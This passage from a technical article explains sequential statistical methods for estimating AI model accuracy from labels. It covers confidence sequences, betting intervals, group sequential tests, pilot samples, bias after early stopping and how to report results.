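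To get an interval that is useful at many sample sizes, the evaluator can spread the starting dollar over many values of $\lambda$, as if opening a separate account for each. The total still can't grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies to it. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a closed formula for accounts spread according to a normal distribution. For results between 0 and 1, the half-width is

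$$h_t = \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\left(\frac t4+\rho\right)\ln\frac{t/4+\rho}{0.05^2\,\rho}} ,$$

where $\rho$ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. With $\rho = 30$ the half-width is 19.0 points at 100 labels, 4.8 at 1,000 and 1.6 at 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero.

### Betting against each candidate accuracy

The bound still allows for the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, whatever the labels show. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid this by taking the gambling literally. For each candidate accuracy $m$ between 0 and 1, they set up a game that is fair if $m$ is the true accuracy. The player starts with $1 and bets on the labels. After $t$ labels the player's capital is

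$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(m)\,(Z_i-m)\bigr) .$$

The bet $\lambda_i(m)$ may depend on all earlier labels but not on label $i$ itself. A positive bet wins when the model is right, and a negative one wins when it is wrong. Keeping the bet between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$ prevents the capital from going negative. If $m$ is the true accuracy, then $Z_i-m$ averages zero, so no strategy makes or loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator rejects $m$ if the capital reaches $20, and the interval consists of the candidates that have not been rejected. For an allowed error probability $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

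Here is one such game, for the candidate $m = 0.5$ with a constant bet of $\lambda = 1$. A right answer multiplies the capital by $1+0.5 = 1.5$, and a wrong one by $1-0.5 = 0.5$. Suppose that the model gets nine of ten questions right:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
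| Capital ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 |

After ten labels the candidate narrowly remains, but another right answer would raise the capital to $28.83 and eliminate it. With the same bet, the capital is already $41 against a candidate of 40%, but only about $3 against 70%. Candidates below 49.5% are eliminated, so the accuracy is above that with at least 95% confidence. A Clopper–Pearson interval for a sample fixed at ten labels would start higher, at 55.5%.

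Bets on right answers can only rule out candidate accuracies that are too low. For a two-sided interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas divide the starting dollar between a player who bets on right answers and one who bets on wrong answers. They also keep every excluded candidate out of later intervals, so the interval never widens. The guarantee still holds because Ville's inequality bounds the chance of ever ruling out the true accuracy.

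A capital process is an e-process for the hypothesis that the accuracy equals $m$. This means that it is a nonnegative quantity, computed from the data so far, whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops, if the hypothesis is true. E-processes are slightly more general than supermartingales, which helps with some hypotheses for which no useful supermartingale exists.

Hoeffding's process is also a gambler's capital, but the odds are unfavourable. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% and $\lambda = 0.172$. Each factor of $L_t$ then has a mean slightly below 1, and after 1,000 labels the expected capital is only about 9% of its starting value. The capital will rarely reach the threshold even against a false candidate, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. Fair bets avoid this loss, and a good strategy adjusts their size to the variance observed in the labels.

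For right-or-wrong labels, there is a strategy simple enough to write in closed form. Before each label, the player estimates the accuracy as $\hat p$, the number of right answers so far plus one, divided by the number of labels so far plus two. The player then bets so that the capital changes by a factor of $\hat p/m$ after a right answer and $(1-\hat p)/(1-m)$ after a wrong one. With $k$ right answers out of $n$, the product simplifies to

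$$K_n(m) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nk m^k(1-m)^{n-k}} .$$

The evaluator keeps every candidate accuracy under which the observed number of correct answers has a binomial probability above $0.05/(n+1)$. This is the large-pool version of a method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) describe in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. They derive it by dividing a Bayesian prior by the posterior, and the version here uses a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely. The interval stays valid even if the prior is badly wrong, although it gets wider. A prior concentrated near the true accuracy makes it narrower.

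For 240 right answers out of 300, this interval runs from 71.4% to 87.1%. It is about as wide as Hoeffding's fixed-sample interval and two thirds wider than Clopper–Pearson's, but it stays valid even if the evaluator checks the results after each of the 300 labels.

### Where the double logarithm comes from

Wang and colleagues asked how many labels any method with such a guarantee must use. They call an algorithm certified for $n$ labels, a half-width of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$ if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it finishes in fewer than $n$ labels and none of its intervals misses. For results between 0 and 1, they prove that a simple sequential algorithm is certified with

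$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

labels. They also prove that no algorithm can be certified with a number of a smaller order for all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. (The published theorem has "> 0" in the condition for this second part, where the proof uses "= 0".)

The algorithm draws items at random and recomputes the average and the following half-width after each label, stopping when the half-width is at most $\varepsilon$:

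$$\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\log_2 n+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The formula comes from grouping the labels into blocks that double in length: label 1, labels 2–3, labels 4–7, and so on. A version of Hoeffding's bound covers every check within a block at once, so the evaluator only has to divide the error probability among the blocks. Block $j$ gets a share of $\delta/(4j^2)$ for errors in each direction, and these shares add up to less than $\delta$. The inner logarithm comes from the block number, since label $n$ is in about the $\log_2 n$-th block. The outer one comes from Hoeffding's half-width, which depends on the logarithm of the error probability. Wang and colleagues write the inner logarithm without a base, but the doubling in their proof makes it base 2.

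The double logarithm grows very slowly. It is 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 5 points and 1.9 when $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of a point, while $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 3.0 at the 95% level. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that $\ln\ln t$ is only 5.2 even after $10^{80}$ observations, about the number of atoms in the universe.

This term is also unnecessary when the evaluator fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance. The proof that no algorithm does better relies on a harder problem, deciding whether the accuracy is above or below some threshold. The precision needed for that depends on the distance between the accuracy and the threshold, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. If the goal is ±5 points, the half-width above depends only on $n$, so the algorithm always stops at label 3,799. An ordinary Hoeffding interval gives the same precision and confidence with 738 labels. The simple algorithm is therefore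 useful only for threshold questions, or when the evaluator may change the target during labelling.

### The price at 1,000 labels

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1000$, the half-width of Wang and colleagues' algorithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(9.97+1)+\ln 80}{1000}} = \sqrt{\frac{4.79+4.38}{1000}} \approx 0.096 ,$$

compared with 0.043 for the fixed-size Hoeffding interval. The double logarithm explains only part of this. Without the 4.79 the half-width would still be 0.066, because treating a whole block of labels together loosens the bound.

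Better constants make the interval narrower. Wang and colleagues take their formula from *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2016). With the constants given in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), its half-width is 7.8 percentage points at 1,000 labels. A formula of the same type by Howard and colleagues gives 6.5. The table compares these with the other methods, all at the 95% level.

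| Method | Half-width at 50% accuracy (points) | Half-width at 90% accuracy (points) | Looks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed size | 3.1 | 1.9 | one |
| Hoeffding, fixed size | 4.3 | 4.3 | one |
| Hoeffding, error divided among ten looks | 5.5 | 5.5 | ten |
| Howard and colleagues, normal mixture tuned to 1,000 labels | 4.8 | 4.8 | every label |
| Betting, closed form | 5.6 | 3.5 | every label |
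| Howard and colleagues, iterated logarithm | 6.5 | 6.5 | every label |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.8 | every label |
| Wang and colleagues, simple algorithm | 9.6 | 9.6 | every label |

At 50% accuracy, the betting interval closes about three quarters of the gap between 9.6 and 4.3 points. The tuned mixture is narrower still, because it concentrates its capital on bets that work well at around 1,000 labels. At 90% accuracy, the betting interval is narrower than the fixed-size Hoeffding interval because it uses the lower variance.

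The methods with a double logarithm give the widest intervals here, even though their widths shrink at the best possible rate in the long run. A confidence sequence spreads a 5% error probability over its whole length, so a bound that is tighter later has to be looser early, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) likewise finds that iterated-logarithm bounds tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. At 1,000 labels, even the naive split over infinitely many looks, at 9.4 points, is tighter than Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which becomes the tighter of the two only after about 1,750 labels.

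In the experiments, every interval contained the true value. This is consistent with how wide the intervals are, but there were only 20 repetitions, and a method with exactly 95% coverage would also have no misses in 36% of such sets of 20.

The fairest comparison for the betting interval is with the best fixed-size interval, which here is the normal one. At 1,000 labels, the betting half-width is 1.8 times the normal one at 50% accuracy and 1.9 times at 90%. This agrees with Howard and colleagues, who report that continuous checking less than doubles the usual width. A normal interval computed once would need far fewer labels to reach the same half-widths, about 310 at 50% accuracy and 285 at 90%. An evaluator who is going to use all 1,000 labels anyway gets no benefit from the wider interval.

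Part of this extra width covers checks that will never happen, since most evaluators have a limit on the number of labels. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, construct intervals that are valid only between a first and a last sample size. One version uses the normal-approximation half-width with a larger multiplier in place of 1.96. For continuous checking from 100 to 1,000 labels, the multiplier is about 2.84, which gives a half-width at 1,000 labels of 4.5 points at 50% accuracy and 2.7 at 90%.

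Another version assigns most of the error probability to the final checks. At 1,000 labels its multiplier is about 2.24, which gives a half-width of 3.5 points at 50% accuracy. At 100 labels the half-width is ten times as large, about 35 points, which is too wide to be useful. Unlike the betting intervals, both versions rely on the normal approximation, so their coverage is only approximately 95% and they need a reasonably large first sample.

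### When the labels come from a fixed pool

When the evaluator draws from a pool without replacement, each label changes what remains. If a candidate $m$ is the true pool accuracy, the pool of $N$ items contains $Nm$ right answers, and after $t-1$ labels the share of right answers among the remaining items must be

$$m_t = \frac{Nm-\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}Z_i}{N-t+1} .$$

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace $m$ with $m_t$ in the capital process, which makes the game fair again. Suppose the ten labels in the worked example had covered the entire pool. If the candidate accuracy is 50%, the pool contains five right answers. The first five labels include four of them, so only one of the remaining five items can be right, and the fair chance that the sixth is right is 20%. The sixth answer is right, so under this candidate all the remaining answers must be wrong. The seventh is also right, which rules out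 the candidate whatever the bets were.

*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes the same substitution as a general recipe that adapts any confidence sequence for bounded results to draws without replacement. It therefore also works for partial credit. For right-or-wrong labels, the closed-form rule needs only the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. A candidate number $M$ of right answers in the pool survives if

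$$\frac{\binom Mk\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom Nn} > \frac{0.05}{n+1} .$$

When the evaluator has labelled the whole pool ($n = N$), the left side is 1 for the true $M$ and 0 for every other candidate, so the interval is a single point, the exact pool accuracy.

How soon this matters depends on the share of the pool that has labels. These are approximate half-widths for a model with 80% accuracy:

| Labels | Pool of 3,000 items (points) | Very large pool (points) |
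|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2,700 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 2.7 |

The column for a very large pool also applies to population accuracy, provided the 3,000 items are themselves a random draw from the population.

The evaluator has to shuffle the items before starting and then label them in that order. Labelling the easy questions first would make the game unfair, and the capital from betting against the true accuracy could then grow.

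If a model is right on a clear majority of items, labelling a small share of them can show that it is right on most. In an example by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, like a pool of 1,000 items on which a model is 65% accurate. In the run they plot, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green.

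## Stopping early compared with spending the whole labelling budget

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator stop after any label, but its interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval for the same number of labels. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude and how much they value the labels saved.

### What each stopping condition lets an evaluator claim

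| Condition | Labelling ends when | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Target half-width | the interval is narrow enough, say ±3 points | The accuracy lies in this interval |
| Clear pass or fail | the whole interval is above or below a threshold | The accuracy is above (or below) the threshold |
| Futility | a pass within the budget has become very unlikely | More labels would probably not have led to a pass |
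| Diminishing returns | another batch would barely narrow the interval | The accuracy lies in this interval, however wide it is |

A model that clears an 80% threshold early may still have an interval from 82% to 96%, which is too wide to rank it against similar models. A precision target is the natural choice for describing how well a model performs, and Pilditch (2026) makes this argument in the case of Bayesian intervals in *Knowing When to Stop*. Evaluators comparing two models can also use an equivalence condition, which ends labelling once the interval for their difference lies within, say, ±2 points. Some evaluators instead stop when two different estimates of the accuracy agree.

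Stopping for futility, when the model is unlikely to pass, supports the weakest claim. Suppose a model must show an accuracy above 85% and the budget is 1,068 labels. It needs about 931 right answers to pass an ordinary test at the end. If it has 443 right after 534 labels (83%), it would have to get 91.4% of the rest right, so the evaluator may as well stop. This result doesn't show that the model's accuracy is below 85%. A futility stop can't make a bad model pass, but it slightly lowers the chance that a good one passes. A stronger claim is sometimes possible when the evaluator is measuring accuracy on a fixed pool of items. If the pass mark is 90% of a pool of 500 items, the model is certain to fail once it gets 51 wrong.

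Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is still the standard method for pass-or-fail questions. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a system for testing AI agents, uses it to check whether an agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. The evaluator tracks how many times more probable the results are at 80% than at 90%. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. Testing stops when the ratio reaches 18, in which case the agent fails, or falls to 0.105, in which case it passes. These limits allow roughly a 5% chance of failing an agent whose success rate is 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 80%.

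A fixed-size test needs 109 trials for the same error rates. *AgentAssay* reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent's success rate is still 90%, and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The figure of 34 looks like a mistake, since Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases. If the true rate is around 85%, the average rises to about 80, and some runs will take more than 109 trials.

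### Group sequential testing with Pocock boundaries

Graders usually return labels in batches, so an evaluator has no use for a guarantee that covers every label. Group sequential tests cover only a planned set of looks. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed the simplest version in 1977, and it works as follows for a threshold $\theta_0$:

1. Fix the largest number of labels and divide it into $K$ equal batches, with a look after each.
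2. At look $k$, after $n_k$ labels, compute how many standard errors the estimate is from the threshold:

$$Z_k = \frac{\hat\theta_k-\theta_0}{\sqrt{\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n_k}} .$$

3. Find the number $c$ for which, if the accuracy is exactly $\theta_0$, there is only a 5% chance that any of the $K$ values lies more than $c$ from zero.
4. Stop at the first look where $|Z_k| \ge c$, and report a pass or a fail. If this never happens, report that the labels did not settle the question.

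The third step requires a computer. The values at different looks are correlated because they share labels. The correlation between an earlier look $j$ and a later look $k$ is $\sqrt{n_j/n_k}$, which is 0.71 when the later look has twice as many labels. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) shows how to compute $c$ from these correlations and the normal distribution.

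The same $c$ gives an interval at every look, $\hat\theta_k \pm c\sqrt{\hat\theta_k(1-\hat\theta_k)/n_k}$, and all $K$ intervals contain the accuracy at once about 95% of the time. An evaluator can therefore use any of the stopping conditions above, as long as the stop comes at a planned look. To reach a given half-width, the number of labels grows with the square of $c$:

| Planned looks | Multiplier $c$ | Extra labels for the same half-width |
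|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.960 | none |
| 2 | 2.178 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 52% |
| 10 | 2.555 | 70% |

The calculation assumes independent labels and a nearly normal $Z_k$. A first look after 100 labels is therefore reasonable for a model at 90% accuracy, where about ten answers are wrong, but not for one at 99%, where about one is. The number of looks must also be fixed in advance, so an evaluator who has no verdict after the tenth look can't label another batch and look again. Error-spending methods instead fix how quickly the 5% may be used up as labels come in, so the number and timing of the looks don't have to be fixed in advance, as *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) explains.

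Pocock's constant multiplier makes early stops relatively easy and the final interval relatively wide. The O'Brien–Fleming multiplier falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at look $k$, which makes early stops harder and the final interval narrower. With ten looks it starts at 6.60 and ends at 2.09, so an evaluator who reaches the last look has an interval only 6% wider than an ordinary one. The O'Brien–Fleming design is the better choice for someone who expects to need most of the budget and wants to stop early only if the result is extreme.

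The average number of labels needed with Pocock looks depends on the model's true accuracy. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) finds that clinical trials with Pocock looks need many fewer patients than a fixed design when a treatment works as well as hoped, but usually need more when it works less well or not at all. Most of the decrease and most of the increase come from going from two looks to four.

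### The Open VLM Leaderboard study

The main test of these ideas on AI benchmarks is *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research. It applied Pocock's method to the Open VLM Leaderboard, which covers 31 benchmarks and 206 models that process both images and text. The experiments seem to use only six of the benchmarks, with about 14,400 questions in all. A model's score is the plain average of its six benchmark scores, so a benchmark with 951 questions counts as much as one with 7,299. The first look at the results came after 600 questions, and later looks came after every 100 more.

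Averaged over the models, the 95% interval reached ±2.5 points after about a fifth of the questions, a saving of 80%. Other targets took more or less:

| Half-width | Share of the questions |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | about 15% |
| ±2.5 points | about 20% |
| ±2 points | about 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about half |
| ±1.35 points | all |

Stopping under a diminishing-returns rule left 44% of the questions unlabelled and widened the interval by only 0.132 points. The widening was small mostly because the score combines six benchmarks of different sizes. If the batches draw equally on all six, which fits the reported widths, the four smallest run out after about 7,500 questions, and further questions improve the estimates for only the other two. The rule stops soon after that, at about 8,100 questions. By comparison, on a single large benchmark, going from 56% of the questions to all of them would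 narrow the interval by a quarter.

The 80% is a saving relative to scoring everything, and the evaluator accepts a half-width nearly twice as large in return. An ordinary interval, computed once, would do better than ±2.5 points with the same questions. The ±1.35 for the full set also includes the cost of all the looks. With the six benchmark sizes and accuracies of around 60%, an ordinary interval for the full set would be about ±1 point. (All these intervals are for population accuracy.)

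Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the sequential procedure usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the whole set without separating them. Overall, it separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated only 55%, but the sequential procedure could use up to twelve times as many questions.

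In another test, the evaluator dropped any model that was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points. This used 30% of all the questions, compared with 50% without the 60-point cut-off. Most of the reduction came from quickly ruling out 86 weak models.

The study reports no check of how often its intervals contain the true score, although its schedule allows for well over 100 looks at the data. An 8-billion-parameter language model graded the answers, so the savings are in model calls and cheap judge calls, and the study leaves the application to human labelling for future work. When it compares many models, it does not correct for the number of comparisons.

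### When stopping early uses fewer labels

Consider an evaluator who wants ±3 points. Without knowing the accuracy, they plan for the worst case of 50% and order 1,068 labels. If the model turns out to be 90% accurate, 385 would have been enough. Looking at the data along the way can recover part of this difference, but the looks have a price:

| Plan for ±3 points | Labels at 90% accuracy | Labels at 50% accuracy |
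|---|---|---|
| One look, planned for 50% accuracy | 1,068 | 1,068 |
| One look, accuracy known in advance | 385 | 1,068 |
| Pocock, ten looks | 653 | 1,814 |
| Closed-form betting interval, checked at every label | about 1,380 | about 3,830 |

With a budget of 1,070 labels and a look after every 107, the Pocock plan stops at the seventh look for the model with 90% accuracy, after 749 labels, 30% fewer than the full budget. For the model with 50% accuracy, it uses the whole budget and ends at ±3.9 points instead of ±3. The Pocock plan needs fewer labels than the fixed plan only if accuracy is above about 82% or below about 18%. The betting interval needs more labels than the fixed plan even at 90% accuracy.

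An evaluator who will stop on the interval's width alone can use a method that needs fewer labels. The width depends on the estimated variance and only indirectly on whether the estimate is too high or too low, so stopping on it reduces coverage much less than stopping on a verdict. Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved in 1965 that ordinary intervals keep their coverage under such a rule as the target width approaches zero. For real sample sizes, *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) tightens the confidence limits until the coverage for a proportion is at least the stated level. Evaluating the 90% model would then take not many more than 385 labels. But the evaluator has to start with a reasonable minimum sample, and must not also stop because the score looks good.

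Stopping as soon as the verdict is clear also saves labels, and how early that happens depends on the distance from the threshold. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, study whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither, within a tolerance. They argue that a budget fixed in advance can waste labels or run out, because nobody knows beforehand how close the change is to the tolerance. Their method uses an automatic judge to choose the prompts and correct the estimate, and keeps the chance of a wrong decision below 5% whenever labelling stops.

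In simulations with a pool of 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, a decision took between 128 and 1,535 labels on average when the two versions gave different answers to every prompt. The highest average came from the least accurate judge and a gain of 7 points, only 2 above the tolerance. When the gain was exactly 5 points, most runs labelled every prompt that could affect the decision. Savings were also limited for real updates to question-answering systems when the gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. In those cases, the sequential method saved less than half the labels that labelling everything would have taken.

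Agent benchmarks vary just as much in how early testing can stop. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results to find what share of the tasks was needed for partial results to nearly always lead to the same decisions as the full benchmark, with no more than 25% of comparisons left undecided. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Lite still had 27% of its comparisons undecided after 95% of the tasks. When one agent had to beat the other by 10 points to count as better, 35% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks were enough.

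An evaluator can't tell in advance which of these cases applies. Sequential plans will probably help when most of the models are clearly good or clearly bad, as when screening hundreds of training checkpoints, but probably not when choosing between two leading models.

### Weighing the cost of labels against the cost of error

The target of ±3 points was arbitrary. If errors have a price, the evaluator can derive the number of labels from it. Suppose that each label costs $c$ and that being wrong by $e$ costs $a e^2$, so that an error twice as large costs four times as much. With accuracy $p$, the average squared error of $n$ random labels is $p(1-p)/n$, and the expected total cost is

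$$c\,n + \frac{a\,p(1-p)}{n} .$$

One more label costs $c$ and reduces the second term by about $a\,p(1-p)/n^2$. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{a\,p(1-p)}{c}} .$$

Robbins proposed this kind of loss in 1959, according to *A Broad and General Sequential Sampling Scheme* (2022). Suppose an error of one percentage point costs $50, so $a$ is $500,000. At 90% accuracy and $4 per physician label, $n^*$ is 106. The labels then cost $424, and the expected cost of error is also $424, because the two terms are always equal at the minimum. At two cents per label, $n^*$ is 1,500.

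A guess at $a$ that is wrong by a factor of four doubles or halves the number of labels bought, which raises the total cost by only 25%. The same $n^*$ applies to a fixed pool unless it exceeds the pool size, in which case the evaluator should label the whole pool. If the labels are already paid for, using one more costs nothing, so there is no reason to stop early.

The formula depends on $p$, which the evaluator doesn't know. Robbins's solution was to start with a small pilot and add one observation at a time until $n$ reaches the $n^*$ computed from the data so far. For right-or-wrong labels, the variance estimate should include a few imaginary right and wrong answers, because otherwise a pilot with no wrong answers would give $n^* = 0$. This diminishing-returns rule has a justified cut-off, since it stops when the next label would cost more than it is worth. It doesn't suit pass-or-fail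 decisions, where extra precision has no value once the verdict is clear.

### A pilot sample followed by a fixed one

The evaluator can also use a pilot sample instead of checking the results repeatedly. The evaluator labels a small sample, estimates the variance, calculates the total number of labels needed for the target half-width, and orders the rest in one batch. The graders work in two rounds instead of ten, and the final interval is an ordinary confidence interval.

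Error in the pilot sample can make the planned sample too small. If the 90% model gets 90 of 100 pilot questions right, the evaluator orders 285 more labels and gets ±3 points. But the model could, by chance, get 96 right. The evaluator would then plan for only 164 labels in total, and the real half-width would be about 4.6 points.

*Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Confidence Interval for the Gini Index* (2026) compares step-by-step sampling with two-stage sampling in simulated household surveys of income inequality. Step-by-step sampling always produced intervals that met the target width, but a considerable share of the two-stage intervals were too wide, especially when the pilot sample was small.

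Choosing the sample size from the unfavourable end of the pilot's interval removes most of this risk. For 90 right out of 100, the Wilson interval starts at 82.6%, which requires 614 labels. That is somewhat fewer than the 653 for ten Pocock looks, and a pilot is much easier to organise. So if precision is the only goal, a pilot is probably the most practical choice. It can't stop early if the verdict is already clear, though, because it has no looks after the first.

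### Reasons to use the whole budget

When the interval for overall accuracy is narrow enough to stop, estimates for individual subjects and rare failures may still be too imprecise. If 385 labels are spread evenly over 14 subjects, each subject gets about 27. For a model that is 90% accurate, each subject's accuracy is then uncertain by about 11 points either way, compared with about 7 points if there are 1,068 labels in total. If no dangerous answer turns up, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.78% with 385 labels and 0.28% with 1,068.

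Labels can also be reused. A reference answer can be used to grade every later model, while a verdict on one model's answer usually applies only to that model. But Zhou, Xie and Liu point out that if graders judge each version's answers separately, the verdicts on the current version can be reused when it is compared with the next one. An evaluator who stops at a different point for each model can reuse fewer of these labels.

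Stopping early may not save anything in practice. If a vendor sells labels in batches of 500, stopping at 749 costs the same as going on to 1,000. Each check on whether to stop also takes time, because the graders wait for the decision. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on cheaper evaluation. They name these delays as a main drawback of adaptive methods, and add that researchers often still have to run complete benchmarks for formal reports because leaderboards and earlier papers give full results.

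### Narrower intervals from a fixed budget

An evaluator who plans to use the whole labelling budget can still choose how to allocate it. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of runs between different tasks and repeated runs of the same task. Their main experiment uses 880 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with five recorded runs per task for each of 16 model configurations. They estimate the share of a configuration's 4,400 runs that pass, using a budget of 1,100 runs.

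The method runs each task once, then runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. All the runs are chosen before any results come in. To get the score, it averages the results within each task, then averages across tasks.

If a task's five runs always agree, a single run per task already gives the exact score. But the evaluator has no way of knowing this without repeats, and Cheng and colleagues prove that a valid interval based on one run per task must sometimes stay wide even when the estimate is exactly right. Pairs of runs that disagree show how much the unseen runs could change the score. In the simplest version of the method, with $M$ tasks, $L$ planned runs each and $t$ repeats, the variance of the score is at most

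$$V = \frac{(L-1)\,U}{2LMt} ,$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the expected number of disagreements. The half-width is about $\sqrt{2V\ln 80}$, plus a small correction. If none of the 220 pairs disagree, $U$ is 3.7 and the half-width comes to about 1 point. A uniform random sample of 1,100 of the 4,400 runs would give about 2.6 points for a model at 50%.

Real models give different results on repeated runs of some tasks, so the gain was smaller. With a tighter version of the interval, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations at 1,100 runs, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. Uniform sampling typically needed 1,760 runs to reach an average half-width of 2 points, while this method needed 1,100. The intervals contained the true score at least 99% of the time, more often than the required 95%, so they could probably be narrower.

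The advantage largely disappears in other settings. With no repeats, the new intervals were wider than the uniform ones for all 16 configurations, and with eight repeats they were narrower for only three. A variant that skipped some tasks to allow more repeats always did worse. When one planned run could include up to 1,000 attempts at a task, the method did better in only 27 of 528 comparisons, and for agents with up to two attempts it did better in 6 of 144. The method also applies only to the fixed set of tasks, and it saves model runs rather than labels. Repeats are still a poor use of money for an evaluator who pays for human labels and wants to estimate accuracy on new questions.

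### Bias at the stopping point

An estimate taken at a data-dependent stop is usually biased, even if every label is correct and every item is a random draw. Suppose that a model has an accuracy of 85% and the evaluator wants to show that it is above 80%. They use two Pocock looks, at 100 and 200 labels, with the multiplier 2.178, and stop at the first look only for a pass. That takes at least 89 right answers out of 100. The binomial distribution gives these averages:

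| Outcome | Chance | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 100 labels | 16% | 90.2% |
| Continues to 200 labels | 84% | 84.5% |
| All evaluations together | 100% | 85.4% |

The evaluations that stop early do so because the model scored well by chance on the first 100 labelled examples, so their estimates overstate its accuracy by more than 5 points. In the evaluations that continue, the model scored less well on those first examples, and the final estimates are slightly too low. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) describes the same pattern in clinical trials that stop early for success.

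Across all evaluations, the bias is only 0.4 points, and it shrinks with larger samples. Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2017, *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial*) prove that it goes to zero for normally distributed results and a fixed number of looks, if the first look does not come too early. But a reader who sees only the evaluations that stopped early with a pass will see the 5-point error. Stopping on interval width alone causes less bias. For the 90% model and a target of ±3 points, the average estimate is too high by roughly 0.2 points, because a sample with unusually many correct answers has a lower estimated variance and so reaches the target width sooner.

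### What to report after an early stop

To interpret an early stop, readers need to know the stopping rule set before labelling began, including the maximum number of labels, the planned looks and the interval method. The evaluator should also report why labelling stopped and whether the estimate is for the pool or the population. For the 90% model above, this statement would be enough: "We labelled items in random order, with looks planned after every 107 labels up to 1,070, and stopped at the seventh look because the interval's half-width had fallen below 3 points. The model was right on 674 of 749 items (90.0%; 95% Pocock interval for ten looks, 87.2% to 92.8%)." If labelling stopped because the model had passed, the evaluator should add that the estimate is probably too high.

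An evaluation that compares many models should also report the pairs it left undecided. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, warn that a stopping rule can appear accurate simply because it decides only the easy comparisons. Ling and colleagues recommend reporting the numbers of items, model calls, human reviews and judge calls separately, along with the elapsed time. They also recommend keeping a complete log of the testing order, because nobody can reproduce the stopping decision without it.

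## Stopping when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible accuracies, and updates it with each label to get the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior's probability. Many Bayesians argue that this interval doesn't need to be widened when the evaluator checks it repeatedly, which would let the evaluator stop after fewer labels.

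### From a prior to an interval

For right-or-wrong labels, the usual prior is a Beta distribution with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Each right answer adds 1 to $a$ and each wrong answer adds 1 to $b$, so $k$ right answers out of $n$ give

$$\text{Beta}(a,b)\ \rightarrow\ \text{Beta}(a+k,\ b+n-k).$$

Bowyer and colleagues use $a=b=1$, which makes all accuracies equally likely. If a model then gets nine of ten questions right, the posterior is Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 83.3% and a 95% credible interval of 58.7% to 97.7%. If it gets 240 of 300 right, the posterior is Beta(241, 61) and the interval is 75.1% to 84.1%, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

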